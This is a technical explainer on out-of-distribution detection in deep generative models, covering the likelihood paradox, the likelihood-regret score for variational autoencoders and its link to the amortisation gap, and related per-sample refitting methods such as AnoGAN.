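# Likelihood regret and other per-sample refitting scores for out-of-distribution detection: how they work, what they cost and how accurate they are

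## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why does a model's likelihood fail at it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (OOD). It is needed because a trained network produces an output for any input of the right shape. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign a photograph of a house number to one of its classes, possibly with high confidence. In medicine or manufacturing, where such an error can have serious consequences, engineers want a check that flags OOD inputs before anyone acts on the output.

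Many of these checks need only forward passes, in which the input goes through one or more trained networks to produce a score. A smaller family re-optimises part of a trained model for the single input under test and treats a large improvement as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. The best-known member is likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) proposed for variational autoencoders in *Likelihood Regret*. Optimising for every input takes much more computation than reading off the probability that the trained model assigns to it, and the case for doing so starts from the failure of that simpler check.

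### Scores, thresholds and two measures of accuracy

A detector gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms, so the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, defines the standard terms. The true positive rate is the share of positives (here, OOD inputs) that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies.

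AUROC, the area under that curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. FPR80 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to catch 80% of OOD inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and five OOD inputs score 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The OOD input scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs (the 4 is below the 5 and the 7, and the 6 is below the 7), so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. To catch four of the five OOD inputs, the threshold must be just below 6. One of the five in-distribution inputs, the 7, is above that threshold, so FPR80 is 0.20. Reversing the sign of every score would lower the AUROC to 0.12, although the scores would still carry the same information,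 with the ranking reversed.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If there is one outlier among 1,000 inputs, a detector with an FPR80 of 0.20 has an 80% chance of catching it but also raises about 200 false alarms.

### The variational autoencoder and its bounds

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). It is a generative model, meaning that it describes a probability distribution over inputs and can produce new ones. A VAE treats each input x as the result of two steps. The first draws a short vector of latent variables z from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The second draws x from the distribution p(x|z) that a neural network, the decoder, computes from z. The likelihood of x is then the average of p(x|z) over everything the prior could supply:

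p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

With a neural decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly, and naive sampling is hopeless because almost every z contributes next to nothing for a given x. A second network, the encoder, narrows the search. It maps x to a distribution q(z|x), normally a Gaussian whose mean and variance are the network's outputs, over the latent vectors that could plausibly have produced x. The encoder makes it possible to compute a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

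ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from the encoder's latent vectors. The second term is a penalty that increases as the encoder's distribution over latent vectors gets further from the prior. It is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the ELBO over the training data.

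Kingma and Welling also give the exact size of the shortfall:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over latent vectors that the decoder and prior imply for x. The bound is tight exactly when the encoder reproduces that posterior. A VAE is fast because it uses one encoder for every input, but that encoder may approximate the posterior less accurately for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

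A tighter estimate comes from Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*. Draw K latent vectors z₁, …, z_K from the encoder instead of one, and compute

L(K) = E[ log ( (1/K) Σₖ p(x|zₖ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x) ) ]

Each ratio compares how well a latent vector explains x with how likely the encoder was to sample that vector. Averaging the ratios before taking the logarithm lets a few good samples make up for many poor ones. With K = 1, this importance-weighted bound is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues prove that increasing K never loosens the bound, and that the bound approaches log p(x) as K grows if the ratios are bounded. Computing it takes K passes through the decoder but no gradient steps.

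Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension:

BPD(x) = −log p(x) / (d · log 2)

The dimension d is the number of values in the input, which is 3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image. Lower BPD means higher likelihood. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of every 8-bit value would give every image exactly 8 bits per dimension.

### The natural detector and its failure

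Maximising likelihood on the training data brings the model's distribution closer to the one that produced those data. A well-fitted model should therefore assign little probability to other inputs, so a natural way to detect them is to flag inputs with low likelihood. The idea goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's 1994 work on novelty detection.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested likelihood as a detector and found, contrary to expectation, that it can be higher for images from an unfamiliar dataset than for held-out images from the training dataset. One test used Glow, a normalising flow (a model built from invertible transformations, which yields exact likelihoods), trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while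 images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from Google Street View, averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, and over 3,072 dimensions the difference is roughly 3,300 bits per image in favour of SVHN. With a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, held-out clothing images averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and the handwritten digits of MNIST averaged 1.833.

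VAEs and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same inversion as Glow on the same pairs of datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows left the result almost unchanged. The curves for the two datasets never crossed during training, so early stopping would not fix the inversion either. However, the inversion occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

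Researchers are still working on the problem eight years later. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) cite AUROC values below 0.10 for flow likelihoods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and they propose adding noise to each input before scoring it.

### Why the likelihood ranks outliers too high

Likelihood fails partly because the most probable point of a high-dimensional distribution can look nothing like a sample from it. The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions peaks at the origin, yet a random draw almost never lands near there, and the log density at a typical draw is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the peak. A detector that flags low density would therefore accept the all-zero vector as in-distribution. Duarte and colleagues discuss this in terms of typicality. Nalisnick and colleagues found a version of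 this in images. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all under their models, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

A short identity shows that better training need not help. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of outliers and M the model. Kim and Yoon, following a 2022 analysis by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, write the average advantage of in-distribution inputs as

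E_P[log M] − E_Q[log M] = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. Perfect training drives KL(P ‖ M) to zero and leaves the two entropies alone. If the outliers are much less varied than the training data, H(Q) − H(P) can be negative enough to outweigh KL(Q ‖ M), and the outliers come out more likely on average.

Nalisnick and colleagues reached a related conclusion by expanding the log-likelihood to second order around the mean that CIFAR-10 and SVHN roughly share. For flows that change volume by the same factor for every input, the sign of the gap in likelihood between the two datasets then depends only on the variance of the pixels. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10), so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. The analysis also predicts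 that greying an image should raise its likelihood, and it did. The derivation does not cover VAEs, so for them it is suggestive at most. Another explanation is that the outlying images are simpler, and one of the corrections that need only forward passes is based on this idea.

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023; a different Xiao), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's official test set appears to come from a simpler distribution than its training set. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the test and training sets were 16.7 apart, compared with 3.3 for two random parts of the training set. Experimenters usually take their SVHN outliers from that test set, so an unusually easy sample of house numbers may explain some of the gap with CIFAR-10, but it cannot explain the MNIST results.

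### How badly it fails in a VAE

Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE, a Glow and a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and reported the average bits per dimension each model assigned to four kinds of test image. "Constant" images are a single colour, and "noise" images have every value drawn uniformly at random.

| Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
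| SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| Constant | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

SVHN images get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images under all three. With the VAE's likelihood as the detector, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.193 in the main comparison, which used 5,000 images from each dataset, and 0.161 in a smaller trial with 1,000. The FPR80 was 0.97, which means that a threshold that catches 80% of SVHN images also flags 97% of CIFAR-10 images.

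Whether high or low likelihoods should be flagged depends on the kind of outlier, which a user may not know in advance. Flagging high likelihoods would raise the AUROC for SVHN from 0.193 to 0.807. But it would lower the AUROC for noise from 1 to 0, because the same VAE gives noise lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 and separates the two perfectly. For CelebA (celebrity faces) and LSUN (scenes), the AUROC is 0.465 and 0.494, which is close to chance in either direction.

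The VAE's averages in the table span a narrower range (2.49 to 5.98, or about 3.5) than Glow's (8.6) or PixelCNN's (9.3). Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because Glow and PixelCNN model every pixel, while the VAE compresses the image into a small latent vector and so ignores some of the information. A correction that depends on a wide gap in likelihood may therefore work less well for a VAE.

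The VAE column in that comparison is probably in nats, the unit Xiao and colleagues use when they discuss these differences in their text. The VAE's 5.98 for uniform noise cannot be in bits, because uniform noise over 256 levels carries 8 bits per dimension and no model can average less than that on it. Converted to bits, the column would read 5.94, 5.24, 3.59 and 8.63, a range of about 5.0. This is still the narrowest range of the three models, though by a smaller margin than in the printed numbers, and the order of the datasets does not change. The pattern is weaker for the models trained on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE's averages span 6.7, between PixelCNN's 6.2 and Glow's 7.6. The evidence that VAE likelihoods are closer together therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

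### Why reconstruction error does not rescue the VAE

A second obvious score for a VAE is its reconstruction error, the distance between an input and the result of encoding and then decoding it. Anomaly detection researchers had often hoped that a model trained only on normal data would reconstruct unusual inputs badly.

A VAE often reconstructs out-of-distribution inputs well. Xiao and colleagues show their CIFAR-10 VAE reproducing house numbers with little visible loss, and their Fashion-MNIST VAE doing the same for handwritten digits. Duarte and colleagues explain that with a large enough latent space and flexible enough networks, encoding followed by decoding approaches the identity function, which copies any input. The size of the latent space therefore has to be tuned, and tuning it against outliers requires knowing what they will look like. Adding a measure of how far the encoded input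 lies from the training data's encodings did not help much either. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a score that combined that distance with reconstruction error reached an AUROC of only 0.279 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The ELBO has a similar weakness because its first term is itself a measure of reconstruction, so a VAE that copies house numbers faithfully tends to give them a high bound.

### Two ways to respond

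One response to this failure is a per-sample refitting score, which needs a separate optimisation run for every test input. Likelihood regret, for example, keeps the trained decoder fixed, re-optimises the encoding for the input, and uses the gain in the likelihood bound as the score. The score therefore measures how much the shared encoder's encoding could be improved for that input.

The other response leaves the trained networks unchanged and corrects the likelihood using only forward passes. Such a score counts as single-pass even if it uses two models or many latent samples. A likelihood ratio subtracts the log-likelihood that a second, background model assigns to the same input. An input-complexity correction uses the input's compressed length in bits, which can be measured with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG.

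## How does likelihood regret work?

Likelihood regret scores an input by how much the likelihood bound rises when the encoding is refitted for that input alone. Training makes the encoder accurate for inputs like the training data, so refitting should raise the bound only slightly for those inputs. The encoder has to extrapolate on an unfamiliar input, so refitting may find a much better encoding.

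Xiao and colleagues took the term "regret" from online learning, in which a program makes a series of decisions and sees the result of each. Regret is the gap between the program's results and those of the best rule it could have followed, judged in hindsight. For a VAE, the corresponding gap is between the encoder's output and the best encoding for the input.

### The algorithm

The procedure needs a trained VAE, a test input x and three settings: the number of latent samples K, the number of optimisation steps S, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

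1. Estimate the log-likelihood of x under the trained VAE, using the importance-weighted bound with K samples.
2. Copy the trained encoder. The copy is the starting point for the refit, and the original stays intact for the next input.
3. Run S steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. Each step changes the copy's weights in the direction that raises the ELBO of x. The decoder's weights do not change.
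4. Estimate the log-likelihood of x again with the refitted encoder and the same K.
5. Subtract the first estimate from the second. The difference is the likelihood regret, and a large value suggests an OOD input.

The optimisation raises the ELBO, but the estimates before and after it use the importance-weighted bound. Xiao and colleagues' formal definition uses the ELBO throughout. This mismatch affects what the score measures.

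When Xiao and colleagues compared reconstructions before and after refitting, the improvement was usually not visible, because their VAEs already reproduced outliers well. The exception was handwritten digits, which the Fashion-MNIST model reconstructed visibly better after refitting. Xiao and colleagues have released their code and VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so users can compute the score without training a model.

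### The encoder variant and the latent variant

The steps above describe the encoder variant, which refits all the encoder's weights. The latent variant runs the encoder on x once, then adjusts the resulting mean and variance directly.

Xiao and colleagues used 100 Adam steps for the encoder variant and 300 for the latent variant, both with a learning rate of 1e-4, a fifth of the rate they used to train the VAEs. Their models have 100 latent variables, so the latent variant adjusts 200 numbers. The encoder variant adjusts all of the encoder's convolutional weights, which number about 1.48 million in the CIFAR-10 model, based on the layer sizes they publish.

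The encoder variant was usually more accurate than the latent variant. With the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.875 on SVHN, against 0.843 for the latent variant. On uniform noise the figures were 0.994 and 0.922, and on single-colour images 0.974 and 0.924. The gap was widest for a VAE trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the outliers (0.924 against 0.842). With the Fashion-MNIST model, the latent variant scored 0.001 higher in a few cases.

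A reviewer asked why refitting the encoder should work better than refitting only the latent distribution, which has fewer parameters. Xiao and colleagues suggest that, for in-distribution inputs, the encoder limits how the latent distribution can move and so keeps the encoding from drifting too far.

That explanation does not fit well with their settings. Adam rarely moves a parameter by more than about the learning rate in one step, so 300 steps at a learning rate of 1e-4 can shift each latent mean by roughly 0.03, which is small compared with the prior's standard deviation of 1. In the encoder variant, each weight can move by only about 0.01, but 4,096 weights feed each output of the CIFAR-10 encoder's last layer. If they all move in a helpful direction, the output shifts by about 41 times the average size of the activations feeding it. At these settings, the encoder variant can probably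 move the encoding much further than the latent variant can, which may explain its better accuracy. Testing the latent variant with a larger learning rate would help to separate the two explanations.

Xiao and colleagues say in their main text that the optimisation runs until convergence. The latent variant runs for a fixed number of steps, though, and probably stops well before convergence when the encoder's initial estimate is poor. The score then depends more on how steeply the ELBO rises around that estimate than on how far it could rise in total.

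### What the score measures

Older forms of variational inference fitted a separate approximate posterior to every observation. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai, 2022) explains that the number of parameters therefore grows in proportion to the data, and every new observation needs its own optimisation. A VAE instead uses one encoder with the same weights for every input, which spreads (or amortises) the computation across inputs. Likelihood regret returns to the older method for one input at a time and measures how much the likelihood estimate rises compared with the shared encoder's.

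The quantity has an exact form. Let q be the distribution that the encoder produces for x, and q* the best Gaussian for that x with the decoder fixed. The identity from Kingma and Welling holds for either of them:

ELBO(x, q) = log p(x) − KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

ELBO(x, q*) = log p(x) − KL(q* ‖ p(z|x))

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the ideal likelihood regret:

regret(x) = KL(q ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q* ‖ p(z|x))

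The log p(x) term cancels, so the score contains no direct information about how probable x is under the model. It measures how much worse the encoder's approximation of the posterior is than the best available one.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) named this quantity the amortisation gap in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, two years before anyone proposed it as an outlier score. They split the ELBO's total shortfall into two parts. The approximation gap is the part that remains even with the best Gaussian, because the true posterior may not be Gaussian. The amortisation gap is the rest, and it exists because the encoder does not find the best Gaussian for each input.

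Their measurements show that the gap is well above zero even for familiar data. They took training images (1,000 each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 100 for a binarised version of CIFAR-10) and optimised the mean and variance separately for every image. The averages, in nats, were:

| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 |
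| CIFAR-10 (binarised) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Likelihood regret can detect an outlier only if the outlier's regret exceeds the in-distribution gap. That gap varies widely between models, so a threshold chosen for one VAE will not transfer to another.

These figures also come from a more thorough optimisation than likelihood regret uses. Cremer and colleagues started from the prior, used a learning rate ten times higher, and averaged 100 latent samples at each step. They continued until the average ELBO over the last 100 steps failed to improve ten times in a row. Scores from Xiao and colleagues' shorter refit should therefore not be read as estimates of the full gap.

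The derivation does not establish that outliers must have larger amortisation gaps, so the case for the score is empirical. Training reduces the gap on the training data but does not control it elsewhere. A larger gap on unfamiliar inputs is therefore plausible, but whether it appears depends on how the encoder extrapolates. The summary of the reviews from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper by Xiao and colleagues, also criticises the paper for not analysing why the method might work or when it might not.

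### A worked example

A model with one latent variable, z, and one observed value, x, illustrates the algebra. Let z follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x, given z, follow a Gaussian with mean z and variance 0.5. We can then calculate exactly everything a VAE has to approximate. The values of x have mean 0 and variance 1.5, and the true posterior over z is a Gaussian with mean x/1.5 and variance 1/3.

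Suppose the encoder always produces the correct variance but its mean is off by d. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance v and means that differ by d is d²/(2v), which here is 1.5d². The best Gaussian matches the posterior exactly, so the approximation gap is zero and the ideal regret is 1.5d².

The encoder is nearly right for an ordinary input, x = 1.5, but undershoots for an outlier at x = 6, almost five standard deviations from the mean. A network might do this if its output flattens out beyond the range of its training data.

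| | x = 1.5 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True posterior mean | 1 | 4 |
| Encoder's mean | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| log p(x), nats | −1.87 | −13.12 |
| ELBO with the encoder's mean, nats | −1.88 | −16.50 |
| Ideal regret, nats | 0.004 | 3.375 |

The regret separates the two inputs clearly. A refit that could move the mean by at most 0.03, as in the latent variant, would also separate them, but with much smaller gains. At x = 6 it would move the mean from 2.5 to 2.53 and gain 0.134 nats, about 4% of the full gap. At x = 1.5 it would move the mean from 0.95 to 0.98 and gain 0.003 nats.

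With a better encoder that returns 4 at x = 6, the regret falls to zero, although the log-likelihood is still −13.12. The formula x/1.5 is a straight line, so an encoder that learned it from ordinary inputs would be right everywhere, and the regret would be zero even at x = 600. A likelihood threshold would catch these outliers. An ordinary input can also get a high regret. If the encoder returned −0.5 at x = 1.5, it would be off by 1.5 and the regret would be 3.375, the same as for the outlier in the table.

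Real encoders are not linear, but the same thing could happen with images that recombine familiar features. A reviewer of the paper by Xiao and colleagues asked whether, for a model trained on red squares, red circles and blue squares, the score would treat a blue circle differently from a photograph of a car. Xiao and colleagues replied that both are strictly OOD and that the blue circle is much harder to detect. The derivation explains why it would be hard for likelihood regret in particular. An encoder that has learned colour and shape as separate latent variables may encode a blue circle almost perfectly, so refitting would barely improve the encoding.

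Regret can also be low for an input that the decoder cannot produce. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain that detectors built on generative adversarial networks (image generators trained against a second network that tries to spot their fakes) assume that no latent vector generates anything close to an abnormal input. To detect an outlier, likelihood regret needs nearly the opposite, an encoding that explains the outlier much better than the encoder's own guess. If every encoding explains it about equally badly, regret is small.

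### Why a more accurate likelihood estimate weakens the score

The algorithm does not compute the ELBO difference from the definition unless K is 1. For larger K it subtracts one importance-weighted bound from another. The convergence theorem of Burda and colleagues, which holds for bounded ratios, applies to the estimate before refitting and equally to the one after it. With the decoder fixed, log p(x) is the same number in both cases, so

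L(K) after refitting − L(K) before refitting → log p(x) − log p(x) = 0

With enough samples, then, likelihood regret would shrink to zero for every input, in-distribution or not. This follows from the algorithm's definition and a published theorem, but no experiment in the paper by Xiao and colleagues tests it. The definition also implies that the measured regret can be slightly negative, because the refit maximises the ELBO while the final comparison uses a different bound with some sampling noise.

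In the reviews of Xiao and colleagues' paper, the reviewer who asked about blue circles also objected to the notation, because p(x) "theoretically doesn't depend on the encoder". The derivation relies on the same fact, which also affects how to interpret the score. Xiao and colleagues describe likelihood regret as the log of a ratio between two likelihoods, one from the best configuration for the input and one from the trained model. With a fixed decoder, however, both configurations have the same likelihood, so the ratio compares two bounds on it, one looser than the other.

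In the worked example, the regret at x = 6 is 3.375 nats with K = 1 and about 2.44 with K = 2. The refitted encoding matches the posterior exactly, so its bound equals log p(x) for every K. Only the first estimate changes, getting closer to log p(x) as more samples compensate for the encoder's error.

A simple calculation suggests that the score still works with the number of samples people use because large amortisation gaps survive at any practical K, though small ones may fade. When two Gaussians differ only in their means and the KL divergence between them is D, the variance of the importance ratios is e^(2D) − 1 times their squared mean. This factor is 853 for the outlier in the example, so an average of 100 ratios is still very noisy. It is above 10³² when D is 37 nats, roughly the amortisation gap that Cremer and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10, and no feasible K would average out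 that much noise. These figures only indicate the scale, because the errors of a real encoder are more complicated than a shift in the mean.

Raising K makes each likelihood estimate more accurate, but it also removes part of the difference that the score depends on, so anyone comparing likelihood regret across studies, or moving a threshold from one system to another, should keep K the same.

### Why the decoder must stay fixed

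If the optimiser may change the decoder as well, log p(x) no longer cancels. The gain then has two parts:

gain = [log p(x) under the new decoder − log p(x) under the old one] + [KL before − KL after]

The first bracket can grow for almost any input, because a decoder with many weights can learn to reproduce a single image whether or not it resembles the training data. Refitting only the encoding keeps that bracket at zero. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that the VAE's structure limits how closely it can overfit one example, because all information about the input has to pass through a small latent vector.

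They tested this by refitting the decoder alone and the encoder and decoder together. The table shows the AUROC for each. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and notMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

| Training data | Outliers | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.988 | 0.189 | 0.124 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.994 | 0.609 | 0.495 |
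| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 1 | 1 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.212 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.691 | 0.526 | 0.468 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.714 | 0.655 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.994 | 0 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.974 | 0.435 | 0.322 |

The ablation supports keeping the decoder fixed, but the results do not quite fit the explanation that a free decoder overfits every input alike. If all inputs gained about the same amount, the AUROC would be close to 0.5. It is far below 0.5 for MNIST, SVHN and noise, so the in-distribution images usually gained more than the outliers did. Noise is the extreme case, where nearly every clothing image or CIFAR-10 photograph gained more than nearly every noise image.

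This is probably because the gain depends on how well the decoder can fit a particular image in a few gradient steps. Random noise has no structure to learn, so the decoder's fit to it improves little. Handwritten digits and house numbers already have high likelihoods under these models and may have less room to improve. Reversing the score would not help, because notMNIST and constant images score close to 1 under the Fashion-MNIST model and would drop to near 0.

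### Sensitivity to beta and to model size

Practitioners often train a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the VAE's ELBO by a constant β. Values below 1 usually give better-looking samples, and values above 1 encourage each latent variable to represent a separate feature of the input. A reviewer of Xiao and colleagues' paper asked whether likelihood regret would also work with such variants.

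Xiao and colleagues report results for β = 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10, which show no consistent trend in AUROC as β increases. For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the encoder variant's AUROC on SVHN was 0.847, 0.835, 0.866 and 0.873, compared with 0.875 at the standard β of 1. On CelebA it stayed between 0.706 and 0.718. On LSUN it was 0.645 to 0.657, slightly below the standard VAE's 0.691. AUROC varied somewhat more for the models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on handwritten digits, from 0.948 at β = 0.5 to 0.997 at β = 5. The tables give one figure per setting with no spread across repeated training runs, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to random variation between runs.

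The size of the model matters more. The derivation suggests it should, since the score exists only because the encoder is imperfect. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap on training images from 1.34 to 1.11 nats for MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats for Fashion-MNIST. If the gap also shrank on outliers, there would be less for the score to detect. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive encoder also hurts generalisation to held-out data, and that limiting its capacity can keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting the training set.

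Xiao and colleagues varied the number of channels in the convolutional layers from a quarter of the baseline to four times as many. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, the encoder variant's AUROC was:

| Channels relative to baseline | SVHN | LSUN | CelebA | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.868 | 0.641 | 0.706 | 0.999 |
| ½ | 0.875 | 0.652 | 0.717 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.974 |
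| 2 | 0.814 | 0.635 | 0.793 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.611 | 0.753 | 0.962 |

They conclude that likelihood regret is robust to capacity, with a slight drop for large models. The Fashion-MNIST models support this, since no AUROC fell below 0.966 at any size. But "slight" understates the drop on SVHN, where AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.790. This means that the score wrongly orders a random pair of one in-distribution image and one SVHN image 21% of the time instead of 12.5%. CelebA was easiest to detect with twice the baseline channels, so model size does not affect all outliers in the same way.

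They attribute the drop to overfitting. The largest models gave held-out CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than the baseline model did, and an encoder overfitted to its training images is less accurate on new images from the same source. Refitting then raises the likelihood of in-distribution inputs by more, which brings their scores closer to those of the outliers. A user can check for this without outliers by comparing the regret on training images with the regret on held-out ones.

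### Trials on Glow and PixelCNN

The reviewers' most common concern was the restriction to VAEs. One wanted tests on the other major types of generative model, and another asked whether the results would hold for data other than images. Xiao and colleagues ran more experiments during the rebuttal period of about a week.

For Glow they refitted only the last coupling block (one of the invertible transformations that make up the model), and for PixelCNN only the last convolutional layer, to limit overfitting to the single input. With models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was close to that of the VAE:

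| Outliers | VAE, encoder variant | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.875 | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| CelebA | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| LSUN | 0.691 | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| Noise | 0.994 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Constant | 0.974 | 0.989 | 1 |

With models trained on Fashion-MNIST, every result was at least 0.964.

The rebuttal also reports results for VAEs on harder or less familiar data. With MNIST digits for training and EMNIST handwritten characters as outliers, likelihood regret reached 0.963, compared with 0.781 for the VAE's likelihood. On a dataset of gene sequences, it reached 0.745, compared with 0.538. It was much less accurate at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs with different classes, reaching only 0.582, compared with 0.489 for the likelihood. That result fits the derivation, since an encoder trained on one set of small photographs probably encodes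 the other almost as well.

The Glow and PixelCNN results are encouraging, and Xiao and colleagues took them as a sign that likelihood regret is a general method, but the score is a different quantity in those models than in a VAE. Glow and PixelCNN compute exact likelihoods and have no amortisation gap. Refitting part of either model changes the probability it assigns to the input. Refitting a VAE's decoder does the same, and that version of the score failed. Refitting only the last block or layer may prevent the same failure in Glow and PixelCNN, but the rebuttal did not test how accuracy changes as more of the model is refitted.

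The reviewer who had asked Xiao and colleagues for these trials raised the paper's score from 6 to 7 but still found the trials a bit rushed, because they tuned only the last layer and left out alternatives such as optimising the latent code directly. That alternative has no obvious equivalent in Glow or PixelCNN. Glow is invertible, so each image has exactly one latent code and there is no better one to find, and PixelCNN has no latent variables. Any refit of these two models has to change the weights that define the probability of the input, so it needs another way to limit overfitting in place of a VAE's fixed decoder.

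## Which other scores refit something for each input?

Likelihood regret is one of several scores that run an optimisation for every test input. They differ in what the optimiser may change and in how they turn the result into a score. Likelihood regret measures how much the fit improves, while other scores measure how badly the input still fits afterwards, or how far it had to move before it fitted.

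| What the optimiser changes | What stays fixed | What gives a high score | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent code of an image generator | The generator | A large mismatch at the end | 500 steps |
| The input itself | The trained model | A large change to the input | 500 steps, or until a loss threshold |
| A VAE's encoder or latent distribution | The decoder | A large gain in the likelihood bound | 100 or 300 steps |
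| A classifier's weights | The training set, which stays in the objective | Several labels that all fit well | 10 passes through the training data per label |

### Searching for a latent code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs an image generator with a discriminator that tries to spot its fakes, but it has no encoder to map an image back to a latent vector. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, filled that gap with a search. Their method, AnoGAN, draws a random latent vector z and adjusts it by gradient descent until the generated image G(z) looks as much like the input x as possible. The search minimises

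L(z) = (1 − λ) Σ|x − G(z)| + λ Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

The first sum compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares them by features the discriminator learned during training, where f is the activations of one of its intermediate layers. Both networks keep their trained weights. Schlegl and colleagues ran 500 steps with λ = 0.1, which they had chosen in earlier experiments with faces, and used the loss at the last step as the outlier score. The pixel differences also show where in the image the mismatch is.

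AnoGAN's GAN was trained on a million small patches from retinal scans of healthy people and tested on 8,192 patches from 10 healthy and 10 diseased cases. A patch counted as abnormal if a specialist had marked at least one of its pixels as retinal fluid. AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the discriminator's own output, which needs no search, and 0.73 for an autoencoder trained against a discriminator. Replacing the feature comparison with an older loss based on the discriminator's final output lowered AnoGAN's AUROC only to 0.88, so most of the accuracy seems to come from the search and the pixel comparison.

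AnoGAN did less well in later comparisons. *Deep Autoencoding Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2018) applied it to multiple sclerosis lesions, where its mean Dice score was 0.375. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. The experimenters stopped training the GAN after 82 rounds, when its brain images were realistic, because further training made them unrealistic. A model with an encoder scored highest in that comparison. GANs also tend to reproduce only part of the variety in their training data. This is a serious weakness for AnoGAN because a normal input from the missing part has no matching latent vector and so gets a high anomaly score.

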